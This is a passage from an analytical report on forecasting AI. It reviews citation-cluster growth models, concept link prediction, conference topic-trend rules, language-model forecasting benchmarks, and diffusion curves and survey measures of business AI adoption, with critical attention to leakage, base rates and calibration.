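| Shift to newer references | 0.100 | How much more recent the cited papers are than is usual for the cluster |

Each indicator counts standard deviations from that year's average. In 2014 the cluster on software-defined networks (computer networks controlled by central software) had values of 5.03, 3.47, 3.12 and 0.54:

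0.473 × 5.03 + 0.292 × 3.47 + 0.113 × 3.12 + 0.100 × 0.54 = 3.80

This was the highest score in computing, and the cluster's share then grew by 45.9% a year. The system ranks clusters by this score, which is not a probability, and flags those at the top. Users see only whether a cluster was flagged, so nobody can check the system's calibration.

Stage alone is a strong predictor. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 17.9% of those at their peak went on to exceptional growth, compared with 6.7% of those that had peaked a year earlier and 0.6% of those that had peaked three years earlier. This is partly by definition, since a cluster below its peak must first make up lost ground. Flagging every cluster at its peak would have caught 82% of those that went on to exceptional growth, with a precision of 18% and a CSI of 17%. The other three indicators have to be judged by how much they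 improve on these results.

### The 2020 test

Klavans and colleagues tested the ranking on two sets of clusters, one built from papers up to 2012 and the other from papers up to 2018. When they included clusters of every size, neither set reached a CSI of 25% in any year. With a minimum of 20 papers, most years passed. The results by field for the older set, with forecasts from 2014, were:

| Field | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Benchmark met |
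|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% | Yes |
| Computing | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% | Yes |
| Biochemistry | 3.6% | 42.1% | 62.2% | Yes |
| Basic physics | 1.1% | 35.7% | 50.0% | Yes |
| Medicine | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% | Yes |
| Engineering | 5.6% | 33.9% | 50.3% | Yes |
| Infectious disease | 2.2% | 31.0% | 42.9% | No |
| Sustainability | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% | No |
| Civics (law, economics, politics) | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% | No |

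Precision in computing was eight times the base rate, and the critical success index (CSI) was about 35%, twice that of the simple peak rule. But the test was easier than real forecasting in two ways. The number of clusters flagged was always one and a half times the number that actually grew, and no forecaster knows that number in advance. The weights also came from the outcomes of forecasts for 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 results are not independent of them. The second problem probably made little difference, because there were only four weights and 161,660 cases.

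According to the study's summary, ten of eleven computing disciplines met the benchmark. That figure comes from the newer clusters, which the algorithm formed partly from citations made after 2014, a form of leakage. With the older clusters, which contain no such information, nine disciplines met it. Some disciplines are also too small to judge reliably. Statistics, for example, had six growing clusters in each set. It passed in the set where the model found four of them and failed in the set where it found two.

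Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters in the older set grew exceptionally, including device-to-device communication and the internet of things. The other two were appliance load monitoring and the energy efficiency of mobile networks. In the newer set, six of the top ten grew, including all five of the largest but only one of the five smallest. Two of the other four had no clear theme, so the algorithm had probably grouped loosely related papers.

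Klavans and colleagues also published live forecasts for AI, covering 2018 to 2021. Their top ten clusters were generative adversarial networks (which learn to produce realistic images), fault diagnosis, convolutional neural networks, image segmentation, deep computational models, image captioning, hate speech detection, ReLU networks, few-shot learning and word embedding. They deferred scoring the forecasts until data for 2021 were available.

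None of these labels mentions the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large language models. Papers about transformers may well have joined the word-embedding cluster, since new papers are grouped by the work they cite. In that case the forecast could be correct without helping a reader foresee the rise of transformers.

### Results after deployment

In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) adapted the method for CSET. They merged four databases, including a Chinese one, and sorted 105 million documents into 126,915 clusters. They kept the 2020 weights but replaced the indicator for newer references with one for how recently other papers had cited the cluster. The model then flagged the top 2,000 of the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 papers in the past year.

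In backtests on three periods between 2014 and 2019, the average CSI was 17%, well below the benchmark and no better than the peak rule's score on the older data. Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute the drop to sparser citation links between the four databases. The average for AI clusters was 19%, but it ranged from 8% to 43% depending on how the random clustering divided the field. The live forecast predicted exceptional growth for 161 of 600 AI clusters between May 2020 and May 2023, including interpretable machine learning, text completion and soft robotics.

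The model did worse in use than in the backtests, where its CSI was 17%. By 2026, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, its precision had turned out to be about 10%. Since the CSI cannot exceed precision, the model's CSI in use was at most about 10%.

The old model's 10% precision may be barely better than chance or about twice as good, depending on what share of the clusters it covered grew exceptionally, because random flags would have a precision equal to that share. ETO reports a share below 9%, but that figure comes from the data used to train a replacement model, for forecast years from 2015 to 2022. The old model ran mostly on the earlier citation-only clusters, which do not correspond one to one with the new ones, and it covered only clusters with at least 20 recent papers. In the 2020 study, about 4% to 6% of clusters above that size grew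 exceptionally. ETO does not give the years or clusters behind its 10%, so it is unclear which base rate applies. With either one, the model's precision is well below the one in three of storm warnings.

The further drop after the backtests could be partly because the weights dated from 2013 and 2014, and partly because the pandemic disrupted publishing soon after the model's first forecasts.

### The 2026 neural network

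CSET had already funded a search for better indicators. The resulting dataset, *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022), covers 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters. ETO's new model uses 141 features, including past paper counts, the share of preprints and review articles, the number of international collaborations and the cluster's age. A neural network combines them into a yes-or-no prediction. ETO considered improving the old regression, which is easier to explain, but chose the network because it predicted much better on test data.

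In that comparison, ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, but both sets covered the same forecast years, 2015 to 2022. If clusters with many preprints grew unusually fast during the pandemic, the network could learn this from the training clusters and score better on the test clusters, even if the pattern ended in 2023. A stricter test would train the network on forecast years up to 2019, whose outcomes were known by the end of 2022, and score its forecasts from 2022. Some leakage would still remain, because ETO drew the clusters in 2025 using papers and citations from after the forecast dates.

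Forecasts of topic growth can do poorly when tested on later years. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted AI papers into 202 topics and predicted how each topic's share would change from one year to the next. Extending each topic's trend in a straight line gave an R² of 0.15, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than giving every topic the true average change. The best of their simple methods, based on how highly cited a topic's authors were, reached 0.17. A method based on citations to the topic's papers had the highest correlation with the actual changes (0.61) but an R² of −2.37, because it badly misjudged the size of the changes. These topics are much broader than ETO's clusters and the methods much simpler than its network, so the results do not show how well the network will do.

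ETO also repeated the growing clusters in the training data until the two classes were balanced, since a network can otherwise score well by always answering "no". As a result, the network's output overstates the chance of growth. A cluster whose features are equally common in both classes gets 50%, although its real chance is the base rate of at most 9%. By Bayes' rule, the output would have to be about 91% before the real chance reached 50%, so a flagged cluster isn't necessarily more likely than not to grow.

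Forecasts from the July 2026 update cover 2026 to 2028, so they cannot be fully scored before 2029. The flagged clusters include vision-language models for robotic control and agentic AI in space exploration. Both were already among the fastest-growing 1% of clusters, so simple extrapolation would probably have flagged them too.

### Data needs and publication lag

The method needs a nearly complete record of the world's papers, with dates, abstracts and reference lists. ETO draws on more than 287 million articles, some under commercial licences, and many of the network's features cover the previous 15 years. ETO's *Documentation* for the map warns that it leaves out papers available only in China-based journals, which is a serious gap for AI.

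The data also arrive late. The 2021 model assumed that a paper takes 150 days to appear in the database, and ETO advises caution with data from the last one to two years. The July 2026 forecasts use data only up to the end of 2025, so half a year of the forecast period had already passed when they came out. Because of these delays, Klavans and colleagues consider such models unsuitable for forecasts of less than two years. They also doubt that the models work beyond five years, because the structure of research changes.

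New fields are the hardest to detect. ETO adds papers to its clusters every month but rarely redraws them, so a new field first appears as growth in an old cluster. Rahkovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the map could miss a line of research that takes off within one to three years. FUSE aimed to find such fast-growing lines of research.

### Growth in papers and growth in capability

FUSE defined the emergence of a technical capability as a process that runs from discovery to adoption and diffusion. The Georgetown models predict publication share, which is far easier to score but measures only how much researchers write about a subject. Research on bias and fairness in AI, one of the areas flagged in 2021, can grow because AI systems keep treating people unfairly. Researchers may also publish less about a problem once someone has solved it. The map excludes trade secrets and other unpublished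 work, so a company can make a large advance that doesn't appear on it.

There is some evidence that growth is easier to predict in fields with practical uses. Klavans and colleagues found that growth was generally most predictable in fields whose papers are often cited in patents, such as biochemistry and computing. They do not claim that one causes the other, and a comparison of nine fields is weak evidence about individual clusters. Forecasters could use the flags to predict AI capabilities only after showing that benchmark scores rise faster in flagged subjects than in unflagged ones.

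## Predicting new topics from the text of AI papers

The Georgetown forecasts depend heavily on citations, which take time to build up. The words in a title or abstract are available on the day a paper appears, so several research groups have tried to predict the direction of AI research from text. Their methods range from counting keywords to prompting a language model to predict what scientists will do next.

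### Science4Cast and links between concepts

Science4Cast was a 2021 competition to predict which ideas AI researchers would combine. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which came from 143,000 papers posted between 1992 and 2020 in four AI categories of arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before peer review. Software picked out candidate phrases from the titles and abstracts, and people removed those that were not concepts. The remaining 64,719 concepts became the nodes of a network, and a dated link joined two concepts whenever they appeared in the same title or abstract. The network has 17.9 million linked pairs, less than 1% of the 2.1 billion possible.

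Each forecasting method received the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021, along with 10 million pairs that had no link yet. The method had to rank the pairs by how likely they were to share a paper by 2021. In another version of the task, the methods had to predict which pairs would share at least three papers.

The simplest method adds up the links that the two concepts already have:

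score = kᵢ + kⱼ

One simple method scores a pair of concepts by adding their numbers of links, on the assumption that popular concepts gain new links. A concept with 900 links and one with 300 score 1,200. Another simple method counts the concepts linked to both, since two concepts with many linked concepts in common are likely to become linked themselves.

Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods. The best ones trained a machine-learning model on dozens of hand-made measures of this kind, including changes in each concept's popularity. Methods that learned their own features from the network did worse, and some did worse than simply adding up links. The journal version, *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction* (2023), reports that hand-made features again performed best. The area under the ROC curve reached 0.93 for predicting a first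 shared paper and exceeded 0.995 for predicting three or more.

Krenn and colleagues tested for leakage because the second figure was so high, and they still regard that figure as unexplained. One source of leakage is the list of concepts, which comes from papers up to 2020. In a forecast from 2016, the list includes terms that nobody had used yet, which reveals that they will appear later. This affects all ten methods, so it matters more for their absolute scores than for the comparison between them.

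Some correct predictions are also of little use because they involve generic phrases. The ten most connected concepts include "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale", and no model is needed to predict that a new method will soon appear in the same abstract as "experimental result".

### High scores with low precision

Only 1% to 3% of the listed pairs go on to share a paper. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs will do so and a forecaster wants to catch 160 of them. If the scores of pairs that will and won't share a paper follow bell curves of equal width, a method with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 will also flag about 1,040 of the 9,800 pairs that won't. Its precision is 160 out of 1,200, or about 13%.

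An area of 0.995 would reduce the false alarms to about 25, but fewer pairs reach three papers. If only ten of the 10,000 pairs did, a model that correctly predicted eight of them would still produce about 25 false alarms, and its precision would be 24%.

*SCoR* (Wang, Sun and Guo, 2026) shows the same problem in real data. It builds a network of 270,687 concepts from 187,848 computer vision papers and predicts which pairs will form a scientific relation within a year, meaning that one concept uses, combines with, replaces or contradicts the other. About two pairs in a million did. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.95. A first filter reduced billions of possible pairs to 75 million candidates, which the model then ranked. Only 12 of its top 100 pairs formed a relation, though this was still hundreds of times more than the 0.02 expected from random picks.

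A less useful model can even have a larger area under the curve. An early version of Wang and colleagues' model, which ignored the recent history of each pair, had a larger area than a rival (0.941 against 0.929), but its average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, was about a fourteenth of the rival's.

Wang and colleagues' model also used the meaning of the text around each concept. In a test of an earlier version, removing this information lowered the area from 0.943 to 0.931, a larger drop than removing either kind of link caused. *Time-Aligned Evolving Concept Graphs for Scientific Relation Forecasting* (2026) similarly reports that new uses of a concept add evidence beyond the network's structure. Pure network measures may therefore have succeeded in 2021 because the text methods of the time were weaker.

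Relations in which one concept replaces or contradicts another matter most to someone tracking progress, but they are the hardest to predict. Only 298 of the 46,466 relations in the test period were of this kind. On these, the models scored about 0.1 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

### Early warnings from conference papers

A simpler approach is to count how often each topic appears and look for signs of a coming surge. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. For each paper, a language model kept the candidate phrases closest in meaning to the title and author-supplied keywords taken together. The researchers then merged variant spellings into standard labels.

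Some topics grew abruptly. The number of papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew more steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

Khanbayov and Kurban flag a topic if it meets four criteria:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
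- It has appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It has between five and 300 papers a year.

They set these thresholds with data from 2017 to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked which topics at least tripled their 2022 count in any year from 2023 to 2025.

| | Tripled | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The precision is 27% and the recall 63%, against a base rate of 13.5%. The Critical Success Index is 23%, close to the 25% for storm warnings. Converted to probabilities, though, the flags improve only slightly on the base rate. A forecaster who gave every flagged topic 27% and every other topic 7%, the rates observed afterwards, would have had an average Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.116 for giving every topic the base rate.

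With 71 flagged topics, the 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 16% to 37%. The true uncertainty is larger, because related topics tend to rise together. The backtest also involved hindsight, because the researchers chose their criteria after studying five successful topics, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a scene-representation method that emerged at the conferences only in 2024.

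The definition of success doesn't adjust for the growth of the conferences, which accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A topic could therefore triple while its share of all papers grew by only 32%. Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, counts as a false alarm because it peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, which is roughly how much the conferences grew. Reinforcement learning has grown nearly ninefold since 2017, but its share has barely changed, at about 6%.

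The criteria miss older topics that start growing again. Interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, grew 4.4-fold but failed the recency test. The backtest also left out topics with fewer than ten papers in 2022, where an early warning would help most. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering, had one paper in 2023 and 97 in 2025.

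### Topics flagged for 2026 to 2028

In the 2025 data, 126 topics meet all four criteria. Khanbayov and Kurban highlight ten of them:

| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Three times the 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Flow matching (a method for generating images and other data) | 30 | 118 | 354 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a network's internal workings) | 27 | 100 | 300 |
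| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| Video generation | 20 | 84 | 252 |
| Multimodal language models (which also handle images or sound) | 12 | 67 | 201 |
| Scaling laws (how performance depends on model size and data) | 19 | 63 | 189 |
| Language-model agents | 12 | 51 | 153 |
| State space models (an alternative to the transformer) | 11 | 42 | 126 |
| World models (which predict how an environment will change) | 10 | 40 | 120 |

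The last column applies the tripling rule from the backtest. If the precision stays at 27%, about 34 of the 126 topics will triple by 2028. Some topics may pass as soon as the 2026 papers are out, but failures can't be counted until the 2028 papers are out, so early results will make the method look better than it is.

Khanbayov and Kurban also give numerical forecasts, which do not always match the rule. They expect papers on reasoning to reach perhaps 500 a year by 2026 or 2027, which would confirm that projection but fall short of tripling. For mechanistic interpretability, they suggest 300 to 500 papers by 2027.

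A fair score also needs fixed labels. "Agent", "agents" and "LLM agents" are separate keywords in the data, and their growth ranges from 4.3-fold to 11-fold, so the choice of label could decide the outcome. The scorer should publish the list of labels in advance and measure each topic's share of papers as well as its count. The scorer should also compare the flags with a simple rule, such as picking the topics that grew fastest in the past year. The 2022 backtest doesn't include such a comparison.

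### Language models as readers of the literature

Keyword counts can show that interest in a topic is rising, but not what researchers will do with it. Language models can try to predict that. PreScience, the benchmark behind the topic-share forecasts described earlier, came out in February 2026 with four stages of prediction: which researchers will work together, which earlier papers they will build on, what they will contribute and how often others will cite it. The current version has seven tasks and uses 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025.

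In the central task, a model receives the key references of a future paper and writes its title and abstract. A language model then rates the similarity to the real abstract from 1 to 10. Ajith and colleagues report these averages:

| Text compared with the real abstract | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Random paper from the same category | 1.3 |
| One of the paper's own key references | 4.3 |
| GPT-5, given the key references | 5.6 |
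| GPT-5 as an agent that can search earlier papers | 5.9 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.0 |

GPT-5 therefore does only moderately better than copying an earlier paper, even though it is told what the new work will build on. A real forecaster would have to predict that too. When the methods had only the authors' names and the earlier literature, the best one found 6% to 7% of the key references. Citation forecasts had an average error of 4.3 in the first year, when papers receive 5.6 citations on average. A straight line through past data gave the best forecast of changes in how often two topics appear together (R² of 0.19).

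In a more open-ended test, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026, *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*) gave models recent papers on a topic and asked for five ideas, without naming any future paper. They then searched the papers of the next three to four months for matches, and repeated this 624 times across 52 topics. With the best prompting method, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 76% of cases, and Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, had one in 95%.

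Qwen's ideas were also much vaguer, averaging 6.5 on a generality scale from 0 to 12, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. Across models, 21% of the most specific ideas had a match, compared with 41% of the most general. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's lead came from vagueness. A forecast such as "researchers will make language models more reliable" would match hundreds of papers, so a hit rate means little without a measure of how specific the ideas are.

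### Plausible methods, unreliable dates

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) presents CUSP, a benchmark that separately tests whether models can recognise a plausible approach and whether they can predict if and when it will work. It covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. Six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, had to judge whether a claimed result would come true, choose the method that produced it, propose a method themselves and predict the date.

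The models often recognised the right method. Their average accuracy on these multiple-choice questions was 65% in environmental science and 53% in AI. When asked whether a result would come true, their average accuracy was between 46% and 52% in every field, about the same as chance. They were also overconfident, and their stated confidence on these questions differed from their accuracy by 16 to 31 percentage points on average. Giving the models relevant papers from before their training cutoffs improved their answers, but much of the gap remained.

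Every model's predicted dates were too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and more than two years for GPT-4o. Part of this error comes from how CUSP selects events. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive in 2025, 2026 or 2027, and a model sensibly predicts 2026. CUSP includes the advance only if it arrived by March 2026, so it leaves out most of the cases in which the model's prediction would have been too early.

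A rule that always predicted the average date of the events after a model's cutoff beat all six models. No forecaster could have used it, because it requires knowing when the events happened, but it shows how little the models' dates distinguished early advances from late ones. The models did best on AI, with an average date score of 0.48, compared with 0.20 to 0.29 in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine.

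CUSP also contains live questions. One was when a system would reach 83% on the computer-use test OSWorld-Verified, where the best score at the time was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83% in May 2026, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is weak evidence because it is a single question, and questions about fast advances resolve first.

People did better than GPT-4o on questions about 100 AI advances when both had the same background material. They were 73% accurate at judging whether a result would come true, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% accurate at choosing the right method, compared with 40%. The participants answered after the events and may have remembered some of them, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also among the weakest of the six models at predicting dates, so the comparison does not show that people would beat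 newer systems.

### Unpublished work and changing words

Like the Map of Science, all these methods miss unpublished company work and pick up published work late. For example, OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, but the number of conference papers on reasoning rose most sharply in 2025, too late to predict the change in capability.

The words for an idea also change. Khanbayov and Kurban's data contain no papers labelled "reasoning" in 2023, probably because the software gave papers on reasoning other labels. Their popularity ranking lists "large language model" and "large language models" as separate topics, in first and second place. Such splits can make a topic seem to surge when authors settle on one term, or hide a real surge while they use several.

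Citations can help track an idea when its name changes. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for little-known research directions from 2019 to 2023 that later became important to established AI topics. They measured interest in 2024 by counting papers that cited the early work, whatever terms those papers used. They then asked language models to name the early directions, given only the established topic and, for some systems, papers up to 2023. The best F1 score was 10.1%, even though some models had probably seen later papers in training. The low score is partly due to an incomplete answer key, since two reviewers considered about half of a sample of unmatched answers plausible.

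### AI-written papers and arXiv's cap

The growing use of AI to write papers makes text data harder to interpret. In October 2026, arXiv capped submissions because it was receiving so many papers written with AI.

More papers create more links between concepts even if nobody's interests change. Suppose two unrelated concepts each appear in one abstract in 1,000. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, the chance that at least one abstract mentions both is about 10%. With 200,000 papers it is 18%. A link predictor trained on the smaller literature would underestimate how many pairs will become linked, and more of the new links would be coincidences.

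Measuring topics by their share of papers corrects for changes in the total number of papers but not for changes in who writes them. A cap on submissions could also shift these shares without any change in interest, if it affected some subjects more than others. Forecasters who use arXiv data should therefore check for a break in the series whenever the submission rules change. Conference data are less affected because reviewers select the papers, although conferences can also receive a surge of submissions.

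AI-written papers may also differ in content. Ajith and colleagues simulated 12 months of research by having AI methods choose the authors and references and GPT-5 write the abstracts. The simulated papers were less diverse than the real ones from the same period, and they increasingly resembled earlier simulated papers. If the same is true of real AI-written papers, topic counts will partly measure which subjects language models tend to write about. Language models could then become better at predicting the literature without becoming better at predicting scientific advances.

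## Forecasting adoption and revenue

Forecasts of how widely people will use AI need data on users and customers rather than counts of papers, which measure what researchers write about. Forecasters usually use a diffusion curve, which describes how a technology spreads through a population. Economists have fitted these curves since the 1950s, when Zvi Griliches studied the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers.

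### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest diffusion curve is the logistic curve that forecasters fit to benchmark scores, here with a floor of zero:

share of firms = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

As before, L is the ceiling, k the speed and m the midpoint. Adoption speeds up while each new user gives others a reason to follow, and slows down when few potential users are left.

In 1969 Frank Bass published a model with a second reason to adopt:

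dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology, and 1 − F is the share who have not yet done so. The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as advertising, which works even before anyone has adopted. The coefficient q measures imitation, which gets stronger as F grows. *Too Human to Model* (2025) explains that a higher p speeds up early adoption and a higher q makes the curve steeper later on.

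Suppose the Bass model has p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year. Adoption begins at one percentage point a year. It reaches 4.5 points a year when a tenth of the eventual users have adopted and 10.5 points when half have, then falls to 3.7 points when a tenth are left. Growth peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q), or about nine years. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve. In both models F is a share of eventual users, so forecasting adoption among all firms also requires the ceiling, which is the share of firms that will eventually adopt.

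### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

The ceiling is as hard to estimate for adoption as for benchmark scores. Both of these logistic curves pass through 5% and then 10% a year later:

| Years after the first value | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 18.9% |
| 3 | 25.8% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 64.6% |

The curves are 1.4 points apart in the second year, a gap that a survey with a standard error of one point can barely detect. By the fifth year the gap is 28 points.

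*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) reports that a Bass model fitted to early solar panel sales had an average error of 47% in later quarters, because adoption had not yet taken on the S-shape that the model requires. A model of individual households' decisions had an error of 16%.

The adoption ceiling may also rise over time. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single curve underestimates adoption, because each wave of AI brings new uses before firms have finished adopting the last one. It adds together three logistic curves, one each for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous AI. The argument is reasonable, but the three curves have nine parameters, and there is almost no data on autonomous AI.

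### Using earlier technologies as a prior

A Bayesian fit of the Bass model can fill part of this gap. It starts with a prior for p and q, often based on comparable products, and updates it as sales data arrive. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) dates this approach to 1984.

The same approach works for the ceiling. Suppose six of ten comparable technologies levelled off near 40% and four near 90%, so the higher ceiling has a prior probability of 40%. A survey in the second year finds 19% adoption, with a standard error of one point. That result is about three times as likely under the higher curve, so the posterior probability of the higher ceiling is 67%. The average forecast for the fifth year rises from 48% to 55%. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because the first two values also come from surveys.

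Hoffreumon and Labhard (2022), in *Cross-country cross-technology digitalisation*, built a full model of this kind for the European Central Bank. They used data from 2005 to 2020 on 30 countries and more than a dozen digital technologies, such as internet banking and e-commerce, but not AI. The model fits a separate logistic curve to each technology in each country. It uses earlier technologies to estimate how fast a new one is likely to spread, until the new one has enough data of its own.

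Their priors together put 90% of the probability on adoption ceilings between 9% and 91%, so the estimated ceiling depends almost entirely on the data. They deliberately did not base the ceiling on earlier technologies, which would not narrow this range much. In the country with the highest adoption, 35% of businesses used e-commerce, 56% used customer-management software and 79% used social media.

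To test calibration, Hoffreumon and Labhard checked where each real value fell within its forecast distribution. If forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the values fall in each tenth of the distribution. Forecasts one year ahead came close to this when a technology had only one to four years of data. Forecasts up to five years ahead were worse, and actual adoption was too often near the top of the predicted range. The pandemic also distorted the results. After the surge in video calls in 2020, the model estimated a higher ceiling for internet calls than for the internet itself.

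Adoption forecasts also depend on which earlier technologies are used for comparison. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* looks at technologies that eventually reached 70% of US households. The trend line for the time they took falls from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. But when Epoch AI included technologies that never reached 70%, the time to reach 10% showed no trend. A forecaster who bases a prior only on the technologies that reached 70% is assuming that AI will too.

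### Curves fitted to AI

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) points out that few quantitative diffusion models for AI exist so far. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic curve to nine annual adoption figures from McKinsey's survey of companies, from 2017 to 2025. The curve's speed k is 0.25, and its R² is only 0.70 because adoption did not follow a clean S-shape.

The paper uses a k of 0.85 for its own forecasts of agentic AI, on the grounds that agents will spread faster than AI in general. A logistic curve takes 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. That is about 18 years with the fitted k and about five with 0.85, so the forecast depends much more on judgement than on the fit.

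Adoption can also fall, which neither the logistic curve nor the Bass model allows. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) tracked the number of weekly users of an AI document tool among 1,200 employees of one large company for 18 months, and found that it dipped and then recovered. The typical errors of both standard curves were more than four times as large as those of a two-part model that can represent a dip. This comparison covers only the fit to past data, which favours the more flexible model.

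### Why the surveys disagree

A forecaster has to choose a measure of adoption before fitting any curve, and the measures differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes, the Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty covers executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports a version of the Census result that weights each firm by its number of employees.

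| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but have 27% of the jobs. If 15% of these firms and 50% of larger ones used AI, 17% of all firms would use it, and those firms would employ 41% of workers. Allen thinks that differences of this kind are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. They do not seem to be enough, since weighting the Census Bureau's result closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between it and the executives' result.

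The rest probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. Davis and colleagues compare a McKinsey estimate of 88% with a Census figure of about 9% for 2024. McKinsey paid people to answer online, and some may not have been executives. Most Census respondents are not executives and may not know what their firm uses. Executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI.

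Even a single survey's results may not be comparable over time if its questions change. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and the measured rate rose from 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025. In November the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the rate for the end of the year was 18%. A forecaster who joined the two series would see more than a year's growth in three months. Multiplying the old series by a fixed factor would not fix this, because the rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed.

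Comparisons over longer periods are even worse. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including a survey in which fewer than 6% of US firms used any of five AI-related technologies in 2018. Comparing that figure with the Census rate of 5.7% for September 2024 would imply that ChatGPT's first two years had no effect on adoption.

The latest results are higher. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported that a quarter of US businesses use AI, citing the Census survey. Gallup surveys employees instead, and its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reported that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Daily use was 8% in mid-2025, so it doubled in little more than a year.

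A stricter definition of adoption can lower the measured level without changing the trend. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at work and 12% used it daily in the past week, but both shares grew by just under a third in a year. Time spent is an even stricter measure, and TechInformed reports that AI use took up 5.2% of US working hours in early 2026, when 43% of workers used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

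Usage logs don't depend on what people remember or choose to report. One of the studies in *From the firm- to the application-level* links ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles and companies' financial accounts, and finds that adoption is concentrated in larger firms that do more research. But such logs cover only one company's customers. If that company wins customers from a competitor, its logs show growth even though no additional firm has started using AI.

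### Measuring adoption from text

Text mining can provide adoption data without a survey. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searches US job advertisements from 2018 to 2025 for AI-related keywords. It counts a firm as an adopter if at least one of its advertisements in a period mentions AI, and measures intensity as the share of the firm's advertisements that mention it.

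The first measure is biased towards large firms. If every advertisement had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with ten advertisements would count as an adopter about 10% of the time, and a firm with 500 about 99% of the time. Intensity avoids this bias. Both measures miss firms that buy a finished AI product and hire nobody to run it. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* fits a logistic curve to Indeed's data, with a midpoint in 2030, but the fit is poor. The paper treats the data as evidence of demand for AI workers, not of AI use.

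Company websites cover firms that are not hiring. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Dahlke and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to identify AI adopters from the text of more than 1.1 million websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. AI spread like an epidemic between firms that were close to each other or had business links. This supports the imitation term in the Bass model, although neighbouring firms may also adopt at the same time because they serve the same customers. Websites are also advertising, so some firms will announce AI that they barely use.

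Mentions of AI in company reports have a similar weakness, since a firm may mention AI as a plan or a risk. A rubric that grades how a firm uses AI can separate these mentions from real use. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) applies such a rubric to the largest listed US companies and finds that adoption has more than quadrupled since 2022, when it was 5%. Technology companies adopted AI very aggressively, while the rest were slow but accelerating.

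Researchers can also estimate how much text AI has written. Suppose a word appears in 1% of documents by people and 5% of documents by AI. If it now appears in 2% of all documents, AI wrote about a quarter of them:

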